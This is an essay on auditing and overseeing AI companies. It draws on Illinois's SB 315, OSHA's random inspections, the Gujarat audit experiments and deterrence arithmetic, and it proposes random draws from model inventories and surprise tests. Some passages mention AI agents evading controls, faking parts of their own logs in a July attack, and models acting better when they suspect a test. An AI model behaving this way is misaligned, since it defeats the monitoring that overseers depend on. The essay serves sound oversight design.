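According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois requires the company to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published, though the company may impose security and confidentiality rules. A summary and a redacted report must be made public within 30 days, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the report, according to the technology supplier Carahsoft.

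DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit "of compliance" with the law's section on safety frameworks. Skadden describes the audit more broadly, as covering the company's obligations under the whole act and its internal controls. On the narrower reading, an auditor would check, for example, whether a company did what it had promised in its framework about biological weapons. The auditor would have no duty to ask about a danger that neither the law nor the framework covers, so whoever writes the framework would also largely decide what the auditor examines.

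The rule on fees addresses only part of the conflict of interest, because a company that can't promise a bonus for a clean report can still hire a different auditor the next year. Illinois's other safeguards, such as requirements for expertise, resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat before the experiment. The comparison is inexact because hardly anyone used the Gujarat auditors' reports, while an AI auditor's report will be partly public and journalists will read it.

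### Could AI audits copy Gujarat?

In Gujarat, a college caught false readings by sending someone with the right equipment to the same chimney. Judgments about AI safety are harder to check, because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. If the first auditor earned a bonus for agreeing with the second, they might only learn to guess what the second would say.

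But parts of an AI audit are closer to measurement. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests on the same version of a model, or reread a random sample of the logs to see whether the first team missed anything. The company would have to preserve that version and the logs. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) similarly argues of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

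The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, is also trying to define what an audit should include. In January 2026 it proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If an audit report stated its level, readers would know how much weight to give it, regardless of who paid for it.

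The shortage of AI auditors is a harder problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it needed. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the CCIA, an industry group, opposed SB 315's timetable, arguing that no credible system of independent AI auditors exists yet. When the law passed, the field had about a year and a half to build one. Assigning auditors at random achieves little if only three teams can do the work and two of them already advise the company.

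As a partial answer, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year where it needs a long time to learn a client's business. A state could, for example, give an AI company's auditor a fixed three-year term, during which the company could not replace it for asking awkward questions. The assured income would also give the auditor a reason to invest in expertise.

A small market might also make auditors more careful, since a team with few possible clients suffers more if it loses its reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that concern for reputation can help, but note that American history suggests it is not enough without regulatory oversight, even in very concentrated markets. Some pressure also remains when companies don't pay the auditor. METR, for example, investigates without payment but still needs companies to give it access.

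Companies can reasonably object that an assigned auditor with access to a model's weights could leak them. They could be allowed to reject an auditor for a stated security reason, with someone else deciding whether the reason is good. They could also pay into a common fund instead of paying the auditor directly. This would be much easier to arrange than a new way of measuring safety.

A state would need to recheck AI audits more often than Gujarat rechecked its audits. If each report has an independent 20 percent chance of a second check, an auditor who files ten false reports has only an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check, while one who files a single false report for its only client, an AI company, has an 80 percent chance. But with so few companies to cover, a state could afford to recheck part of every audit.

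Accurate reports would also need to lead to consequences. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were the ones that risked losing their electricity. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, so an honest audit could give the attorney general evidence against a company that had publicly claimed to comply.

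## How an AI overseer could divide its attention

A fine deters a company from hiding a problem only if the company thinks somebody is likely enough to look for it. Suppose a company gains $2 million by hiding a problem in one area of its work, such as the logs of its internal AI agents. It pays a penalty of $10 million if an overseer finds the problem, and a check of the right area finds it half the time. If the overseer checks that area with probability p, the company can expect to pay an average of

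p × 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million × p.

Hiding the problem stops being worthwhile once this reaches $2 million, so the overseer must check the area with a probability of at least 0.4.

Suppose there are six such areas and the overseer can make two checks a year. If it picks two areas at random, each has a one in three chance of being checked, and the expected penalty is about $1.7 million. The company gains by hiding a problem in every area. The two checks find one problem on average and leave five hidden.

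The overseer could instead announce that it will pick its two checks from five named areas. Each of the five then has a two-in-five chance of being checked, so the company hides a problem only in the sixth. The overseer finds nothing, but only one problem stays hidden. If the overseer kept its choice of five areas secret, the company would still estimate a one-in-three chance of a check in every area and hide all six problems.

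In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) worked out when such announcements help. If a few police cars could be anywhere on a long road, drivers may think a fine so unlikely that they all speed. The police then do better to announce where they will be, which deters speeding at least there. If they have enough cars to deter speeding everywhere, they should keep their positions secret, because an announcement would tell drivers where they can speed without being fined. The same reasoning applies to exams. Students who find learning hard may study only if they know what the exam will cover, while more able students learn more if they don't know.

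The overseer in the example would need an average of 2.4 checks a year (six areas × 0.4) to deter the company everywhere. Two would be enough if fuller records let each check find the problem 60 percent of the time, because the necessary probability of checking each area would fall to one in three. A penalty of $12 million would have the same effect.

If the penalty is too small, no number of checks will deter a company from hiding a problem. Illinois can fine an AI company up to $1 million for a first violation. If a check finds the problem half the time, a company that is certain to be checked faces an expected fine of at most $500,000. The fine alone won't deter it from hiding something worth more than that, though lawsuits and lost customers may add to the cost.

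The company also learns from an announcement which area won't be checked, but the overseer can change the list each year. In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) showed that occasional periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime. An AI company that hid a problem in this year's unchecked area would risk having that area checked next year. Changing the list helps if the problem leaves lasting records, but helps less if the company can clean it up before the next check.

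### When inspectors drew lots

American workplace inspections provide some evidence on whether firms respond to the threat of a check. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. They have chosen some of the inspected workplaces at random.

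*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by about 9 percent and their cost by 26 percent after an inspection. A Department of Labor review rated this evidence moderate because the researchers did not have the list from which inspectors had picked workplaces and had to find comparable ones themselves.

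For a later study, the same researchers obtained OSHA's national lists. Each year OSHA listed about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and another 7,000 with the next highest. If a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software chose among them at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent.

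The size of the effect is uncertain. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that the researchers' pre-specified analysis found a fall of only 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, which narrowly missed statistical significance. That analysis did not account for the many workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected in a later year, so it probably understates the effect.

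An inspection that prevented even 0.8 injuries would justify its cost to OSHA. Each inspection cost the agency about $3,400, while Johnson and colleagues put the social cost of one serious injury at about $53,500. This comparison leaves out what employers spent on improvements. There are no comparable figures for checks on AI companies.

The threat of an inspection, unlike an inspection itself, had no visible effect on injuries. Workplaces just above the cutoff for the main list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. But among workplaces near the cutoff that OSHA did not choose to inspect, Johnson and colleagues found no fewer injuries the following year in those above it than in those below it.

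OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list until an inspector arrived unannounced, and the cutoff usually changed from year to year, so managers could hardly have known their chances of being inspected. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the arithmetic of deterrence. The result is compatible with Lazear's argument that thinly spread inspectors need to announce where they will look, but also with managers not making such calculations at all.

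In the study's simulations, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by using machine learning to find the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. It could have prevented nearly as many by inspecting those where it expected the most injuries. An AI overseer with six companies to check has far too few cases to train a machine-learning model, but the second result suggests that ranking areas by expected harm may work almost as well as predicting how each company will respond.

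### Judgment or chance?

The pollution regulator in Gujarat usually relied on its inspectors' judgment. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested what happened when the regulator added random visits. The experiment covered 960 plants, according to a summary with the same title by J-PAL, a research centre that runs field experiments. The regulator more than doubled its inspections of 481 randomly chosen plants and had no say in which of these got the extra visits.

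The plants' compliance improved only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on visits they chose themselves. When they chose, they visited half the plants less than once a year, but might make ten visits a year to the ones they expected to be dirtiest. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the chosen visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. The inspectors had poor information about most plants, and better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

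An experiment on drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan suggests the opposite. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) had some police stations keep a checkpoint at the best location and others move it among three locations. Moving the checkpoint cut accidents at night by 17 percent and deaths at night by 25 percent, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. Drivers had learned where the police were. Banerjee (2017) reported in the experiment's registry entry that the best policy would put half the checks on roads where the police expected less drunk driving.

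The two results make more sense together when one considers how easily people can avoid a check. A drunk driver can take another road, while a textile plant can't move its chimney. Similarly, an AI company can't easily move or repeat a training run that used thousands of chips for weeks, but its staff can quickly move a task to another internal tool or release a different version of a model. This suggests using judgment to choose checks on large activities that are hard to move, and choosing at random among those that a company could shift once it knew where the overseer was looking.

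Firms can also learn how an inspector works. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) studied a ban on selling hake, a common fish, during its breeding month in Chile. They randomly varied how often inspectors visited markets and how predictable the visits were, then sent people posing as shoppers to check whether vendors still sold hake. Predictable visits lost their effect as vendors moved sales to other days and markets. Frequent visits worked less well than occasional ones because vendors learned from the extra visits where inspectors looked, and many hid the fish but sold it to anyone who asked.

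### A plan for 100 days

Suppose an overseer has 100 evaluator-days a year for one AI company. It could divide them like this.

| Days | What the evaluators examine | Who or what chooses it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | The most serious risks | The overseer's own ranking | Gujarat's inspectors |
| 25 | Models, uses and records drawn from a complete inventory | Chance | OSHA's lottery |
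| 20 | Leads from incidents, staff and users | People outside the company's management | OSHA's inspections after complaints |
| 15 | Matters the company left out | Gaps in the company's reports | OSHA's visits to employers that did not report |

No regulator has tested this division on an AI company, and the exact numbers are matters of judgment. But regulators already combine some of these methods. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audit firms, selects most of the audits it reviews by risk and the rest at random. The audit firm has "no opportunity to limit or influence" the choice, according to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*. The PCAOB's *2026 inspections procedures* describe the same approach.

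OSHA's current programme comes closer to the plan. *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) directs inspectors to four groups of workplaces: those with high injury rates, those with rising rates, a random sample of those with low rates, and a random sample of those that didn't submit their figures. OSHA inspects the low-rate workplaces to check that their figures are right, and the non-reporting ones so that employers can't avoid inspection by not reporting. Under an earlier version, OSHA carried out 652 inspections between April 2023 and December 2024. These found more violations per inspection than its other planned inspections outside construction, although serious violations were about equally common.

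**The ranked risks** get the most days because the evidence from Gujarat suggests that experienced inspectors choose what to inspect much better than chance. Their share is no larger because an AI overseer's information comes largely from the company it is checking. The overseer should announce the subjects, so that the company expects a thorough check of them, but it should not announce the tests.

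The company's engineers usually know its systems best, so an overseer that ignored their advice would waste time. The overseer could first rank the subjects it might examine, then ask the engineers what it had missed and record every change it made as a result. The record would show whether their suggestions always moved days away from the same subject.

**The random draws** protect against a ranking that the company has influenced. Suppose the inventory has 200 entries, ten of which involve a serious problem that the company has not reported. If the company's reports make all ten look harmless, the overseer might never check them on the days it assigns by ranking. If it also draws 25 entries at random and spends a day on each, it has a 75 percent chance of drawing at least one of the ten. If a day's check finds an existing problem half the time, the overseer has a 48 percent chance of finding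 at least one.

Some of these days should go to results that look unusually good, as in OSHA's sample of low-rate workplaces. A blog post by the Center for Progressive Reform complained that when OSHA chose workplaces by injury rate alone, it visited many that complied fully and missed dangerous ones that had reported inaccurately. But Johnson and colleagues found no sign that workplaces adjusted their figures to stay just below the cutoff. OSHA also checked a random sample of the reports against employers' own records and could impose large fines for errors. An AI overseer could repeat a few of the tests a company used to rate its model as low risk.

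Tips are better than random sampling for finding rare events. If 1 percent of a company's agent logs show an agent evading a control, a random sample of 300 logs has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one log in 10,000 does, the chance falls to 3 percent, but an engineer who has seen such a log can tell the overseer where it is.

Staff need legal protection to give overseers information. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. It doesn't protect an employee who takes the same concern to a private evaluator such as METR. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. A state that relies on private auditors could extend protection to staff who give them information,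 while still letting companies forbid the release of model weights or instructions for making weapons.

An overseer that follows up a tip may also expose the person who sent it. If it suddenly asks for one team's logs from one week in May, the company may guess who talked. The random draws can help protect informants. If the overseer requests records from several teams at once and never explains why it chose each one, the company can't easily tell whether a request came from a tip or a random draw. In OSHA's lottery, by contrast, inspectors told a workplace that they had come because of its high injury rate.

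Tips can be mistaken or malicious, and a competitor could send hundreds of them. The 20-day limit keeps tips from taking up the whole plan. If few good leads arrive, the overseer can use the remaining days for random draws.

**Omissions** include risks a company has dropped from its safety framework, questions it refused to answer, and exclusions listed in earlier evaluations. An overseer could have started its list with what METR said it had not examined at OpenAI. Many omissions will have innocent explanations, so the overseer could investigate a random sample of the smaller ones, as OSHA does with employers that fail to report.

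After a year, the overseer can compare the results. Suppose 40 ranked days produced eight serious findings and 25 random days produced five. Both rates are 0.2 a day, which suggests that the ranking was no better than chance. The overseer should look for better information or move days to the random draws. With so few findings, it should wait for a second year before making a large change. It should also weigh the findings by severity, since one dangerous failure may matter more than ten small ones.

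### An inventory the company can't quietly shorten

The random draws work only if the inventory is complete. For an AI company, it should list

- every version of its most capable models, including unreleased ones;
- every internal use in which AI agents act without a person approving each step;
- every training run above a certain amount of computing power.

The company has to write this inventory, so the overseer needs a second source to check it. METR did something similar when it traced messages from the agents' message board back to the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The overseer could check the list of training runs against the company's records of computing use. If the inventory accounts for only 85 percent of the hours the company's chips ran, the overseer can ask about the other 15 percent. This would reveal a missing large run but not a small one, and an experiment with a small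 model can still produce a dangerous method.

Companies may object to the cost of keeping such a list. They already have reason to track computing power closely because it is expensive, and listing only training runs above a minimum size would keep the list short. Keeping old model versions and complete logs would cost more. The overseer could require companies to keep everything for a fixed period, such as a year, and only the drawn items for longer.

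The overseer should make the draw after the company has submitted the inventory, using random numbers that neither side can predict. OSHA also limits its own offices' discretion. Their staff must use the agency's software to pick workplaces and open an inspection at every workplace in one batch before starting the next, with a few exceptions. This makes it harder for an office to skip a workplace for being difficult or well connected. An AI overseer that hopes for a company's future cooperation may need a similar rule.

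### Surprise versions and private tests

A company that knows which version of a model an overseer will test can prepare that version for the test. The overseer could name a version from the inventory that same morning. The nearest precedent is unannounced factory inspections, such as those in the FDA's trial in India. The company would have to keep versions ready to run, including any it had withdrawn after an incident. OpenAI deactivated the main model behind the July attack, so a rule would need to allow tests of such a model in a secure, isolated setting.

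The overseer also needs tests the company has not seen. Experience in Chile suggests that it should use each test sparingly, because every use may teach the company something about how the overseer works. The company runs its models on computers it controls, so it could record the test questions and train later models on them. The overseer could reduce this risk by running the tests on its own equipment, but then the company would have to trust it with the model's weights. Testing on the company's site with recording switched off would be a compromise, although the overseer would have to verify that it was off.

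Surprise and secrecy don't help if the model can tell a test from real use. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, and a model could behave better for that reason, much as Volkswagen's cars polluted less in the laboratory. This is a strong reason to spend many of the random days on records of ordinary work, since a model can't prepare for a check made after it has finished the job. Evaluators can also rerun a real task with one detail changed and see whether the model acts differently.

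Records can be unreliable too. Some agents in the July attack faked parts of theirs, so the overseer should compare an agent's account of its actions with logs the agent couldn't edit, such as those of the computers it connected to. Tests and records are most useful together, because a test can reveal what a model would do in a rare situation that no record contains.

### Permission to follow a lead, and what to do about a refusal

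An evaluator who finds something unexpected needs the right to investigate it. OSHA offices can widen a planned safety inspection to include health hazards, such as dangerous chemicals, if the workplace's history or industry gives them reason to. METR had no such right at OpenAI, even when OpenAI staff told it about earlier message boards.

Companies are right to worry that an unlimited right to extend the scope would let evaluators browse trade secrets. The agreement could let an evaluator extend the scope to any system or period connected with a finding, after recording the reason. The company could ask someone independent to review the request, but would have to preserve the records in the meantime. Evaluators could read the most sensitive records only on the company's premises.

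If the company still refuses, the overseer can publish the refusal without revealing the secret. It could write, for example, that "the company declined to provide logs from two of the 25 uses we drew", so that readers know how much is missing. The company should be able to publish its reason beside this statement.

The overseer can then draw an adverse inference, treating the silence as a sign of bad news. This is unfair if the company has no evidence to give, the exception Dye identified, so the overseer should draw the inference only when it knows the evidence exists. An entry in the inventory would normally establish that.

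An overseer can also consider a failure to report when choosing where to look, without treating it as proof of wrongdoing. OSHA does this when it sends inspectors to a sample of employers that did not report. An inspection takes up some of an innocent employer's time, but a fine for an unproven violation would be unjust.

### What the law already allows

The laws most directly relevant to these measures are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Of these, the AI Act gives an overseer the widest powers.

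| Measure | Where something similar has been tried | What current AI laws provide |
|---|---|---|
| Complete inventory | The FDA's files on drug trials | None of the four laws requires one |
| Randomly drawn records | OSHA, PCAOB and METR | The European Commission can demand documents, and an Illinois auditor can ask for whatever the audit reasonably needs |
| Versions chosen without notice | Surprise factory inspections | No clear power |
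| Private tests | Road tests of Volkswagen cars | The Commission can run its own |
| Wider scope | OSHA | The Commission can make a further request, but an Illinois auditor must stay within the law's audit |
| Published refusals | METR, by agreement | No general requirement |
| Adverse inference | OSHA's visits to employers that did not report | The EU can fine a company for refusing, but no law presumes that the missing evidence is bad |

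The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies or if the model may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It has been able to enforce these requests since August 2026. But each request must state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline, which makes surprise evaluations difficult. The Act's documentation rules concern models that a company puts on the European market, so a model it uses only internally may never appear in the files.

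SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries could help officials rank risks, but the companies write them, and the law gives the agency no power to sample the underlying records at random. New York's law also relies on what companies publish and report.

An Illinois auditor could probably check whether a company had followed its framework by drawing records at random, since sampling is ordinary practice in accounting audits. The law doesn't require this, though, and the company can choose an auditor that prefers to read what the company has prepared. Illinois could close this gap by requiring the auditor or the state to select the sample.

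METR's agreements with companies, and the agreements under which the American government does its testing, could include any of these measures without a new law. The easiest to add would be a random draw from a list the company already keeps, with a published count of any items the company declined to provide.
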